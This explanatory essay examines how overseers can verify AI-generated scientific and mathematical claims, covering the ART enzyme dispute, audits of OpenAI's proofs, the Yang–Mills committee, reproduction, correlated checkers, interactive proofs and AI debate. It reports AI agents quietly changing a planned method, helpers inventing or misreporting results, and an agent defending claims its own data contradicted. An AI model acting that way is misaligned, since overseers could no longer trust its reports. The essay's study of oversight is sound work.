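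The delay limits how much an AI system can learn from its mistakes. If each round took two days of design and three weeks of testing, a project could complete about 16 rounds a year. A system that revises a proof until Lean accepts it might make that many attempts in an afternoon. Laboratories can partly make up for this by testing many designs at once, as they did with the binders, but the designer still has to wait for the results.

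Some of the delay has little to do with chemistry. In Anthropic's experiment with the instrument files, one kind of measurement took two or three minutes and the other took about ten. The contract laboratory's report arrived four days after the first measurement, partly because its chemists had other work to do. Claude analysed both files within 25 minutes and put the compound's purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%.

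Faster analysis can also introduce errors. In a follow-up measurement, Claude first reported that four peaks had disappeared, when only two had. It caught this mistake itself, but an overseer who relies on its reports needs to know how often it fails to catch its mistakes.

Some checks of proofs are also slow, such as the comparison Hansen's team made between OpenAI's paper and its Lean code. In both that case and A-Lab's, the slow part was establishing whether the tested object was the one in the claim. But mathematicians could download the whole Lean proof, while Leeman and colleagues had to work without the powders or the original measurement files.

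### An enzyme system with two discoverers

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a discovery that Claude had supposedly made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The dispute that soon followed is easier to understand if we ask separately whether the discovery is real, whether it is new, and who made it.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Claude agents searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for *reverse transcriptases*, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The search lasted 21.5 hours and produced 19 reports. One agent found evenly spaced repeats in the DNA of a virus that infects bacteria, beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. The layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists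 adapted for gene editing. Anthropic named the new system ART, for "array-associated reverse transcriptases".

Part of the claim is well supported. In laboratory tests, Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from an infected *Staphylococcus* bacterium, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The repeats are therefore unlikely to be a database error.

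Nobody has shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs, and its purpose is unknown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that ART may be a new gene-editing mechanism, but the tests so far don't show any editing. The firms knew which property to measure in the binders, whereas the scientists studying ART have to work out what it might do before they can test for it.

The reverse transcriptase in ART was already known, according to Goel (2026) in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, so the claimed novelty lies in the repeats and a partner gene. Anthropic said it knew of no earlier published work that described the whole system.

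Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years without publishing their work. The Irish Times article *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022, and that a company he had advised included them in a patent filing the next year. He says his group identified the repeats and their RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that he and others had discussed these systems with Mestre for years.

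Both sides may be right about novelty, since ART could be new to the published literature but familiar to the specialists who work on it. The agent searched the literature before filing its report, but such a search can't find an unpublished manuscript. A-Lab's test for novelty had a similar weakness, because many known compounds are missing from the catalogue it relied on.

It is harder to say who found ART. Mestre had used Claude for years and had shown it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the system. He worried that later models might have been trained on these drafts. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists have no access to them.

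In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he can't show that Anthropic took his work. He now thinks it more plausible that human experts guided the search to a greater degree than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists with expertise in the field.

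*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, cites session transcripts in which Claude recognises the repeats while examining the DNA directly. The transcripts are evidence that an agent noticed the pattern during the search, but they don't rule out that its training or instructions led it there. Settling that would require records of the training data and the exact prompts, because no experiment on the enzyme could show what led the agent to it. Anthropic was more careful about this with the binders, and included two targets from recent competitions partly so that Claude couldn't rely on earlier successes in its training data or online.

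Whether the agents had help from Mestre's material also affects how much the Copenhagen work supports Anthropic's finding. If they had none, two groups noticed the same repeats separately, and it is less likely that either was mistaken. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if his drafts somehow guided the search. Even without that influence, both groups analysed a 2022 experiment that recorded the RNA of these viruses during infection, according to The Irish Times, so an error in that experiment could have misled them both.

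## What does independent reproduction add?

As with the two ART groups, any claim to have reproduced a result raises the question of whether the work was independent. How much the second result adds depends on what it has in common with the first.

### Four ways to get the same result again

People use "reproduction" for at least four activities, and each exposes different errors.

| What someone does | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
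|---|---|---|
| Reruns the same code on the same data | Missing files, invented or miscopied numbers | Bugs, bad data, the wrong question |
| Repeats the experiment with new samples or data | Chance results, contaminated samples, careless handling | Flaws in the design or in how people read the measurements |
| Reaches the result by another route | Mistakes in the original method | Mistakes in anything both routes rely on |
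| Builds on the result | Mistakes that make the later work fail | Mistakes in parts that the later work ignores or takes for granted |

Compiling OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code again only repeats the same check, so it would give the same result even if the formal statement were wrong. A laboratory that repeated A-Lab's whole procedure would probably have made the same disordered powders and misidentified them in the same way.

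When an AI system repeats an experiment, it may also quietly change it. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, set AI agents to work on four machine-learning projects, three of which failed. In one, the plan called for a particular combination of a simulated world and a tree search. Training hit its time limits with 1% of the steps complete, and the coding agent switched to a simpler method. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may stick to the plan better. But an overseer who hears that an AI system failed to replicate a finding should first check what the system actually ran.

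### The audit of OpenAI's ten results

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten open problems, in fields ranging from sphere packing to quantum games. An internal version of Astra produced the arguments. People used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and it then wrote the Lean proofs. Using one model throughout doesn't weaken Lean's check of the formal statements, but if the model misread a problem, it could have repeated the mistake in the argument, the manuscript and the formal statement.

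Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of the ten chapters. They found no surviving confirmed error in any principal result. They also warn that 18 documents are not 18 independent reviewers, and that many of the assessments checked only part of a proof. Three chapters have just one assessment each. For Chapter 1, a reviewer separately calculated the central constant,

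$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{e}\right)\approx 0.6044,$$

and got OpenAI's value, but did not rederive all the estimates behind the theorem.

The audit is not independent. Sienicki and Sienicki disclose that they organised the review project and wrote some of the material they audited. They also used generative AI to help write and check their article.

The main reservation concerns Chapter 8, on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which gives the largest possible volume of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, and another asked for major ones because several steps in the analysis were too compressed to check. Neither found an error, but Sienicki and Sienicki class the verification as incomplete. Later work by Liu, which several AI systems helped to produce, concerns the shapes that reach the maximum volume. It doesn't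 verify OpenAI's proof that no shape can exceed that volume.

In Chapter 6, the mistake was in the checking. The chapter is about two players who share quantum entanglement and play many rounds of a game at once. One condition in the proof is

$$\frac{1}{n-|D|}\sum_{i\notin D}\mathbb{P}\bigl(\overline{W_i}\mid W_D\bigr)>\delta.$$

Here $n$ is the number of rounds, $W_i$ means that the players win round $i$, $W_D$ means that they win every round in a set $D$, and the bar means "not". The condition is therefore that, if the players win every round in $D$, their chance of losing a round outside $D$, averaged over those rounds, is greater than $\delta$. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, which changed losing to winning. An early audit then reported an error that the altered formula did seem to contain. Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew the objection after looking at the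 typeset page. Ten careful reviewers working from the same extracted text might all have made the same objection.

### Other routes to the ten results

Mathematicians soon produced related results, some of which support OpenAI's conclusions more directly than others.

In Chapter 4, OpenAI disproved a conjecture that Alain Connes made in the early 1980s. Mathematicians can build an object called a von Neumann algebra from any group, and Connes conjectured that for a certain class of rigid groups the algebra determines the group. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, gives a separate counterexample. Both constructions combine a commutative group $D$ with a second group $H$ that acts on it. The algebra depends on how $H$ moves the points of a space associated with $D$, but not on how those points add together, so different groups can have the same algebra. OpenAI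 keeps $H$ and changes $D$, while Zhou keeps both groups and changes how $H$ acts on $D$.

If OpenAI's construction contained a mistake, Zhou's would still show that the conjecture is false. But Zhou gives only two groups with the same algebra, so OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite family of them still depends on its own proof.

Zhou had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. But the reproduction is only partly independent, because GPT-5.6 Sol and other AI tools found most of the construction under Zhou's guidance, and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the same company as Astra. The two models may well share training data and weaknesses. Zhou checked the argument personally and used Lean to check selected parts, which makes a shared mistake less likely.

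Chapter 7, on the *closest vector problem*, has stronger support. The problem is to find the point of a many-dimensional grid nearest to a given target. OpenAI proved that even approximating the shortest distance to within a factor of $n^{1/400}$ is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Sienicki and Sienicki report that Song later raised the factor to $n^{1/8-\epsilon}$, for any small $\epsilon>0$. Gao (2026) reports in *Mathematics and Efficiency of Song's CVP Hardness Reduction* that Song's result now reaches $n^{1/2-\epsilon/2}$.

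For a grid in a million dimensions, ignoring $\epsilon$, these factors are about 1.04, 5.6 and 1,000. An answer within 4% of the right distance is also within a factor of 1,000, so if the looser task is hard, the stricter one is too. Song's theorem therefore implies OpenAI's, as long as both use the same definitions. Song's proof starts from 3SAT, a standard hard problem, rather than from OpenAI's theorem.

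Gao also explains why Song's factor could hardly be larger. If the problem were NP-hard at a factor of $0.37\sqrt n$, "no" answers to problems in NP would always have short certificates too, which most researchers doubt. A claim of NP-hardness beyond that limit would have been a warning sign. But Song's and Gao's papers are still preprints, and GPT-6 Astra helped Gao with the research and the writing.

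### Building on the non-sofic group

In Chapter 3, OpenAI constructed the first group known not to be *sofic*. Roughly, a group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can approximate it as closely as we like. The proof uses a general criterion, which implies that if a sofic group $G$ contains a subgroup $J$ arranged in a certain way, then every finite piece of $J$'s multiplication table also appears in some finite group. OpenAI used the binary Leavitt algebra to build a $G$ whose $J$ lacks this property, so $G$ can't be sofic.

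*A torsion-free non-sofic group* (Fournier-Facio, 2026) uses the same criterion but no Leavitt algebras. Its examples would therefore still hold if OpenAI had made a mistake with those algebras, but both constructions depend on the criterion being correct. The criterion builds on earlier work by Kun and Thom, who have since studied OpenAI's proof and found more non-sofic groups.

Other papers add less support than you would expect from their number. *An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group* (Sandhu and Thom, 2026) starts from another OpenAI construction. *Non-sofic Tarski monsters* (2026) uses Fournier-Facio's theorem, so any mistake in that theorem would carry over into the paper and might never be detected there.

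Close study of the proof exposed a problem with credit that tests of correctness can't detect, since it would remain even if all ten theorems were true. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Fournier-Facio describes reading the proof as he would a human's. He and his colleagues found that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University says that the sphere-packing proof used an argument from his 2016 paper without crediting it. OpenAI had announced that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade, and later corrected this wording.

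### Right answers with wrong explanations

A result can hold up under both rerunning and repetition even if its explanation is wrong. Eulig (2026) calls this "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism" in *Position*. He gave AI coding agents a simulation of particles passing a light detector in ice and asked them whether the arrival times of the light could distinguish muons from electrons. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the task 20 times, five with each of four sets of instructions. Two Gemini 2.5 models made another eight attempts.

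A muon produces a sharp burst of early light, so a good measure is the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first one. When the instructions were open-ended, three of the five agents instead calculated the share that arrived in the first 20 to 25% of each event's total time span. At 10 metres from the detector, this share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents attributed the difference to electrons producing a more concentrated burst of early light.

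The one-nanosecond measure gives 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons on the same data, so muons have the sharper burst. The agents' measure separated the two particles because electron events contained about eight times as many photons, including a few very late ones. If nearly all the photons arrive within 10 nanoseconds but one arrives after 100, the first quarter of the time span is 25 nanoseconds long and contains almost all of them. At 25 metres, where both particles produce only about four photons per event, the agents' measure gave 0.51 for each and did not distinguish them.

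At 10 metres, rerunning the agents' code or running a new simulation would have confirmed the difference. But someone who believed the explanation might wrongly expect the measure to work at 25 metres too.

Eulig found a correct answer with a wrong explanation in 4 of the 20 Claude attempts and 3 of the 8 Gemini attempts. An agent willing to abandon a false belief could still make this mistake. In one version of the task, the instructions included a false claim about electrons, and all five Claude agents rejected it based on their data. One of them then defended its preferred measure with claims that its own tables contradicted.

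Eulig proposes a test under changed conditions. Someone uses the agent's explanation to predict which way a measurement should go in a situation the agent didn't use as support, then compares the prediction with data from that situation, running the simulation again if necessary. If the prediction fails, a person reviews the claim before anyone accepts it. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash argued that electrons should always have more widely spread arrival times than muons, but its own data showed the opposite at 20 and 25 metres.

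This test caught four of the seven cases. The other three needed a different check, calculating the one-nanosecond measure on the same data. An overseer can only do that if they already know the right measure, and for a new discovery they usually won't. Eulig also designed both checks after classifying the attempts himself, so catching all seven is weak evidence of how many new cases they would catch. As with any successful prediction, a pass doesn't show that the explanation is right.

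### When an AI agent repeats a study

An AI agent given only the research question could also look for a result by another route. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* with two unpublished papers about AI. One was about how to describe and control the personas of language models, and the other was about how to detect when new data differs from what a model for tables of data expects. Claude Opus 4.8 agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. They could not see the original papers, whose authors then graded the agents' work.

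The agents did all the engineering, including fixing broken computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and supplying code to reproduce their results. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after weak tests on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets.

On the second question, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap". When an agent fails to reproduce a discovery, an overseer should consider both that the discovery may be false and that the agent may have given up too early.

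A second attempt at the table question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way. But two questions are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred approaches. Stronger models have since come out.

### Getting the same answer five times

The easiest way to seek agreement is to ask the same model again. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) reports how often models repeated their correct answers when they tried each question five times. The benchmark has 99 questions about real biological data, such as which gene someone had switched off in a set of samples. The correct answers come from how the experiment was done or from separate tests, so they don't depend on a scientist's interpretation. At least one human expert solved each of 76 questions,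 and none solved the other 23.

The table covers the questions that a model answered correctly at least once.

| Model | Questions | Right in 4 or 5 runs | Right in only 1 or 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Solved by a human expert | 86% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not solved by the experts | 44% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Solved by a human expert | 75% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not solved by the experts | 22% | 56% |

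Claude Mythos Preview wrote this analysis, and Anthropic's staff thought it was sound. The figures for the harder questions are based on very few cases. Opus 4.6 answered them correctly in 23.5% of its runs, which fits the percentages in the table only if it solved nine of the 23 questions at least once. One more or one fewer reliable solution would change its 44% by about 11 percentage points.

Even so, the pattern is a problem for an overseer who wants to accept whatever answer most runs agree on. On the hardest questions, where she most needs help, this rule would often reject a correct answer that appeared in only one or two runs. It could also accept a wrong answer that the model gives every time. The table counts only correct answers, so it doesn't show how often this second error happens.

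Finding the same result again matters much less when the result is easy to check. AlphaEvolve needed to find its arrangement of 593 spheres only once, because anyone could then confirm that the spheres fit.

### When agreement between AI systems counts

Using several AI checkers helps only if they don't all miss the same mistakes. Suppose a share $b$ of wrong results contain a mistake that none of the checkers can recognise. For the rest, each checker independently misses the mistake with probability $m$. The chance that $k$ checkers all accept a wrong result is then

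$$b+(1-b)\,m^k.$$

If $b$ and $m$ are both 5%, one checker accepts about 9.8% of wrong results. Two checkers together accept about 5.2%, and ten accept almost exactly 5%. If the overseer wrongly assumed the checkers were independent, she would expect two of them to accept less than 1%.

Nobody seems to have measured $b$ for AI systems that check research, but it is probably not zero. Eulig's three agents chose the same wrong time window in separate attempts, though they were all copies of one model. Using another company's model may not prevent shared mistakes, because the Gemini agents also defended measures of spread with explanations that their data contradicted. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, models from two companies showed similar weaknesses. That makes shared mistakes more plausible but doesn't show how often two models would miss the same error.

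A second look by the same model can still be useful. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which an agent's helpers invented or misreported results, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five. An invented number is fairly easy to catch by comparing it with the experiment's output, but judging whether the experiment was any good is harder. One AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts of the papers that the human experts later rejected.

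The strength of the evidence also depends on what the systems agree about. Two systems that separately calculate the same ten-digit constant are very unlikely to have matched by chance, although both may have started from the same wrong formula. It is weaker evidence if both report finding no error, because they may have overlooked the same one.

An overseer can estimate how often her checkers all miss the same mistake by giving them proofs or studies that she knows are wrong and counting how many every checker accepts. The estimate will probably be too low, because she can include only mistakes that somebody has already noticed.

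## What if checking a result takes the same new knowledge as finding it?

An overseer can plant mistakes in a proof to test her checkers only because she already knows what is wrong with it. With a genuinely new result, nobody may know enough to recognise a mistake. This can happen in four ways:

- The argument uses concepts that only its author has, even if the conclusion is easy to state.
- Existing terms can't express the claim. Nobody could have written a specification for a claim about electron spin in 1800, for example.
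- No instrument can measure what the claim predicts. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930, but physicists first detected one in 1956.
- Judging whether the result is new requires knowing a literature scattered across many fields and decades.

### The abc conjecture

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. It concerns positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ that have no common factor and satisfy $a+b=c$. Let $\operatorname{rad}(abc)$ be the product of all the primes that divide any of the three, counting each prime once. In $3+125=128$ the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so this product is 30, much less than 128. The conjecture is that such cases are rare. For every $\epsilon>0$, only finitely many triples satisfy

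$$c>\operatorname{rad}(abc)^{1+\epsilon}.$$

The statement takes a few lines, but the proof takes over 500 pages and relies on inter-universal Teichmüller theory, a framework Mochizuki had developed largely alone. Few number theorists made much progress in understanding it.

In March 2018 the mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture with him. Their report, *Why abc is still a conjecture*, describes what they consider a serious gap in the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, an inequality that the rest of the argument needs. The proof measures related quantities on several copies of the real number line and then compares them. Scholze and Stix argue that the copies match up consistently only if some of them are rescaled, and that this rescaling makes the inequality too imprecise to be useful. It is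 a bit like measuring two tables with different rulers and concluding that one is shorter, when the rulers' units might differ by a factor of a hundred.

Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had misunderstood the theory. He said the theory deliberately keeps several objects separate, but their simplified version treated those objects as identical, so they had refuted an argument he never made. Scholze and Stix saw no reason why keeping the objects separate would help.

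The dispute is largely about whether Scholze and Stix's simplified version of the new theory is faithful to the original. They tested the theory by putting it into concepts they already had, which is what any outside checker would try first. But a third person can't judge whether that lost something essential without understanding the original too. Counting experts doesn't settle the dispute either. Most people who claim to have mastered the theory accept the proof, but people who found it unconvincing had little reason to spend years mastering it.

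Mochizuki's institute published the papers in its journal in 2021, after more than seven years of refereeing. He was the journal's editor-in-chief but took no part in handling them. Publication changed few minds, and Scholze repeated the objection in a published review the same year.

In 2025 Mochizuki himself took up the idea of formalising the theory in Lean. This could help, because it would require an explicit map wherever the proof compares two copies of an object, and both sides could see which identifications the argument needs. A complete Lean proof would also settle the conjecture, whose statement is easy to check. But it might not settle the argument of 2018, since the formalisers could have avoided the disputed step. A failed attempt would settle even less, because Mochizuki's supporters could again blame the translation.

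### What the Yang–Mills committee checked

OpenAI already had a Lean proof when it announced its Yang–Mills claim, so the experts had a very different task. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions match experiments extremely well. But nobody had proved that the quantum theory exists as a consistent mathematical object. The Millennium Prize problem asks for that proof and for a proof of a *mass gap*, which means that exciting the field above its lowest-energy state always takes at least some fixed amount of energy.

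*Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик* (Antipov, 2026) describes the approach, which divides space-time into a grid of tiny cells, defines the theory on the grid, and then shrinks the cells to recover continuous space-time. Earlier attempts ran into trouble at the last step. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, believes that ten people like Balaban would have completed the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the proof needed an enormous amount of work but perhaps no concepts as unfamiliar to experts as Mochizuki's.

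OpenAI's model produced an informal proof on 9 September 2026 and finished the Lean version of the Yang–Mills part on 16 October, according to a company statement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a blog post by Peter Woit of Columbia University. In its 26 October announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for them.

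The five physicists acting as shepherds for the Yang–Mills proof, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, began with checks narrower than following all 1,147 pages. On 3 November they wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that they were checking whether the Lean definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones, and whether the formal proof agreed with the informal one. On 10 November they said they were satisfied that the model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which leaves out matter particles such as quarks. They published about a million lines of Lean but withheld the long manuscript. They had used OpenAI's Astra to study the code, and Mint reports that they did not claim to understand the proof fully.

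The check revealed a problem that Lean could not have found. Douglas and colleagues say in their statement of 25 November that the formal theorem OpenAI offered was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Writing those tests required expert knowledge of quantum field theory, but not a full understanding of the proof. This partly explains why the physicists reached a verdict about two weeks after the announcement, while Mochizuki's referees needed years.

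The same statement ended the secrecy. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI had called for immediate release, and Woit had objected that the company was publicising claims that outsiders could not challenge. The committee still thinks a short, fixed delay is useful, but says the physics community should decide on that. Until the community does, the committee will not hold anything back. It released all the remaining material, marked as unassessed, with a list of known problems.

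As of 25 November, the committee had accepted the existence proof for pure Yang–Mills theory, and the mass gap remained open. OpenAI also claims to have constructed quantum chromodynamics (the theory of quarks and gluons) and a "unified completion of the Standard Model". Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* describes the assessments of this material as highly incomplete. He points out that the supposed completion has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs. If so, even a flawless formal proof would not justify calling it a completion of the Standard Model.

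Woit also disputes that the accepted proof solves half of the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes a passage from the official description that excludes "weak-existence (compactness)", unless other techniques establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the standard axioms. A *compactness* argument shows that a sequence of approximations stays within bounds, so some selection of its terms must converge. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … stays within bounds, for example, but the limit can be 0 or 1 depending on which terms you select. Similarly, a compactness argument may show that the shrinking grids have a limit without showing that there is only one or establishing much about its properties.

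This objection gets some support from Antipov's report that the work does not establish a unique infinite-volume limit. The committee's stronger tests may address part of it, but passing them shows that the theory can properly be called Yang–Mills, which is not obviously the same as meeting the prize conditions. Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the official description with Witten, is on the committee, so the disagreement is unlikely to come from ignorance of the rules.

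### Is it enough to know that something is true?

The committee has in effect vouched for a theorem whose proof it doesn't fully understand. Mathematicians had complained about a similar situation after the Navier–Stokes announcement. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano said the paper doesn't indicate which parts are important, which are routine, or how one idea leads to another. Maynard was one of 25 Fields medallists who signed a statement about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians.

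Someone who needs such a theorem only as a premise can still rely on it. Mathematicians routinely cite theorems whose proofs they haven't read, although usually somebody else understands those proofs.

Knowing that a result is correct may not be enough to use it. One example is OpenAI's claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which it announced on the same day as the Yang–Mills proof. The hypothesis sets a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems, and Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* notes that hundreds of papers rely on it. If the disproof is correct, a researcher can stop assuming the hypothesis without following the argument. But to build a faster database, she would probably have to understand what the argument implies about algorithms and whether it applies to problems of realistic size.

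Tristan Buckmaster hoped for something similar from Navier–Stokes. Knowing only that some smooth flow can break down is of little help to an aircraft designer, but Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight would probably give researchers new tools for understanding complicated flows, and in turn better models of turbulence and aircraft lift.

Understanding a proof also gives some protection against a bad specification. A person who sees how the proof works may notice that the same argument would "prove" something false, or that it never uses a condition that should matter. But the physicists caught a weak theorem without fully understanding its proof, so understanding is not the only protection. An overseer can reasonably accept a result that nobody understands if her use of it depends only on the statement and people who understand the statement have tried hard to find fault with it. She has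 much less reason to rely on the result in new conditions.

AI systems may also make results easier to understand. Woit reports that within hours of the Lean release, other groups were using AI agents to write explanations of the proof from the code. Those explanations need to be checked against the code.

### The Erdős problems that were already solved

In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Paul Erdős left hundreds of such problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of them online. As The Decoder reports, Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misinterpretation". On his site, "open" means he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed.

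The researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts. They had used Bloom's label as a test of novelty, but the label described what one careful person knew. A Lean proof of all ten solutions would not have revealed the mistake, because it was not in the mathematics.

The claim that a result is new is another claim that something doesn't exist, in this case earlier work with the same result. One old paper can refute it, but proving it would require ruling out every earlier paper, thesis and conference talk, including those that use different terms for the same idea.

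AI systems are good at searching the literature. Terence Tao regards tedious work of this kind as their most immediate use in mathematics. The same GPT-5 results would have been an impressive demonstration of literature search if OpenAI's staff had described them as that. It would be sensible to have a second system search for earlier versions of any supposedly new result before anyone announces it.

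The search also has to cover the ideas in the proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that, after a later OpenAI result, the mathematician Melanie Wood said she and her colleagues had recognised very similar ideas in the literature that the model had not credited. The Yang–Mills committee likewise found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work it relied on. In both cases, people who already knew the field noticed the missing credit.

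### Teaching, splitting and testing

Checkers who lack the concepts can be taught them if the new ideas can be learned with reasonable effort, and an AI system could answer as many questions as they have. But the teacher is often the only person or system that understands the theory. When a student objects, the teacher decides whether the student has found a mistake or misunderstood. Workshops, surveys and years of correspondence about Mochizuki's theory did not settle the dispute over it.

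Another remedy is to split the result into steps small enough for someone to check without understanding the whole. Lean does this, and it would work for an argument full of strange concepts as long as someone could define them exactly. The definitions inside the proof can be unfamiliar if the final statement uses only familiar ones. The abc conjecture meets this condition, but the Yang–Mills theorem meets it less well because its statement must define a quantum field theory. A claim that can't be expressed in existing terms doesn't meet it at all.

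Sometimes a checker can test a new theory by its consequences for things she already knows how to measure. Physicists couldn't detect Pauli's neutrino in the 1930s, but they could measure the electrons emitted in radioactive decays. These electrons had a range of energies, as if something unseen were carrying off the rest of the energy. Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory assumed the neutrino existed and predicted how the electrons' energies should be distributed, which physicists could test with existing instruments.

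These tests are only as good as the link between the theory and the consequence. The missing energy did not by itself show that neutrinos existed, and Niels Bohr considered the possibility that energy was not always conserved. The limitation is more severe in mathematics, where checking the abc conjecture on a trillion triples can't prove it, because the conjecture allows any finite number of exceptions. If a new theory implies only what people already believed, they have little to test.

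### Questioning a stronger prover

A fourth remedy is the *interactive proof*, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. A weak verifier asks a powerful prover questions that the prover can't predict. Suppose you have two balls that look identical to you, and a friend claims that they differ in colour. You put them behind your back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, show them again, and ask whether you swapped them. You repeat this 20 times. If the balls differ, your friend can answer correctly every time. If they don't, she can only guess, and her chance of being right all 20 times is about one in a million, so 20 correct answers can convince you that the balls differ even though you can't see the difference.

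For a set $L$ of true claims, a verifier $V$ must satisfy two conditions, where $P$ is the prover:

$$\text{Completeness: } x\in L \Rightarrow \exists P:\ \Pr[V \text{ accepts } x \text{ from } P]\ge \tfrac23,$$

$$\text{Soundness: } x\notin L \Rightarrow \forall P:\ \Pr[V \text{ accepts } x \text{ from } P]\le \tfrac13.$$

Completeness means that an honest prover can usually get a true claim accepted, and soundness means that any prover will usually fail to get a false one accepted. The verifier can bring both error rates close to zero by repeating the questioning and taking the majority verdict. Soundness is an unusually strong guarantee because it limits the false-positive rate even for a prover that does everything it can to pass.

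The *sum-check protocol* shows how a checker can question a prover instead of redoing the work. Suppose a prover claims that the values of $g(x,y)=2xy+x+3y$ add up to 10 over the four cases where $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so the only numbers are 0 to 100.

1. The prover sends $s(x)=g(x,0)+g(x,1)=4x+3$. The verifier checks that $s(0)+s(1)=3+7=10$.
2. The verifier picks a random $x$, say 5, for which $s(5)=23$. The prover sends $t(y)=g(5,y)=13y+5$, and the verifier checks that $t(0)+t(1)=5+18=23$.
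3. The verifier picks a random $y$, say 2, and calculates $g(5,2)=31$ herself. It matches $t(2)$, so she accepts.

A prover who claims that the total is 11 has to send a wrong formula for $s$. Two different straight lines agree at no more than one of the 101 numbers, so the verifier's random choice almost always leaves the prover with another false claim to defend in the next round. The prover gets through both rounds undetected with probability at most $2/101$. With four cases this method saves the verifier no work, but with 30 variables the sum has over a billion terms, and the verifier still needs only 30 rounds and one calculation of $g$.

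In 1990 Adi Shamir used this technique to prove that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes all of NP and probably much more. But the honest prover may need an impossible amount of computing power.

### When debate works

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge. Suppose Alice claims that 1,024 numbers add up to 5,000. She states the total for each half of the list, and Bob says which total is wrong. They then split that half the same way. After ten rounds, one number is left, and the judge looks it up. If Alice's first claim was false, at least one of her totals is false at every stage, so Bob can always lead the judge to a number she misstated. With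 perfect play, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE.

But real systems don't play perfectly. Alice might split a false claim into a thousand steps so that finding the bad one is too hard for Bob, and perhaps for Alice too. Bob may have good reason to think the conclusion is false and still lose, because he can't say where the mistake is. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*.

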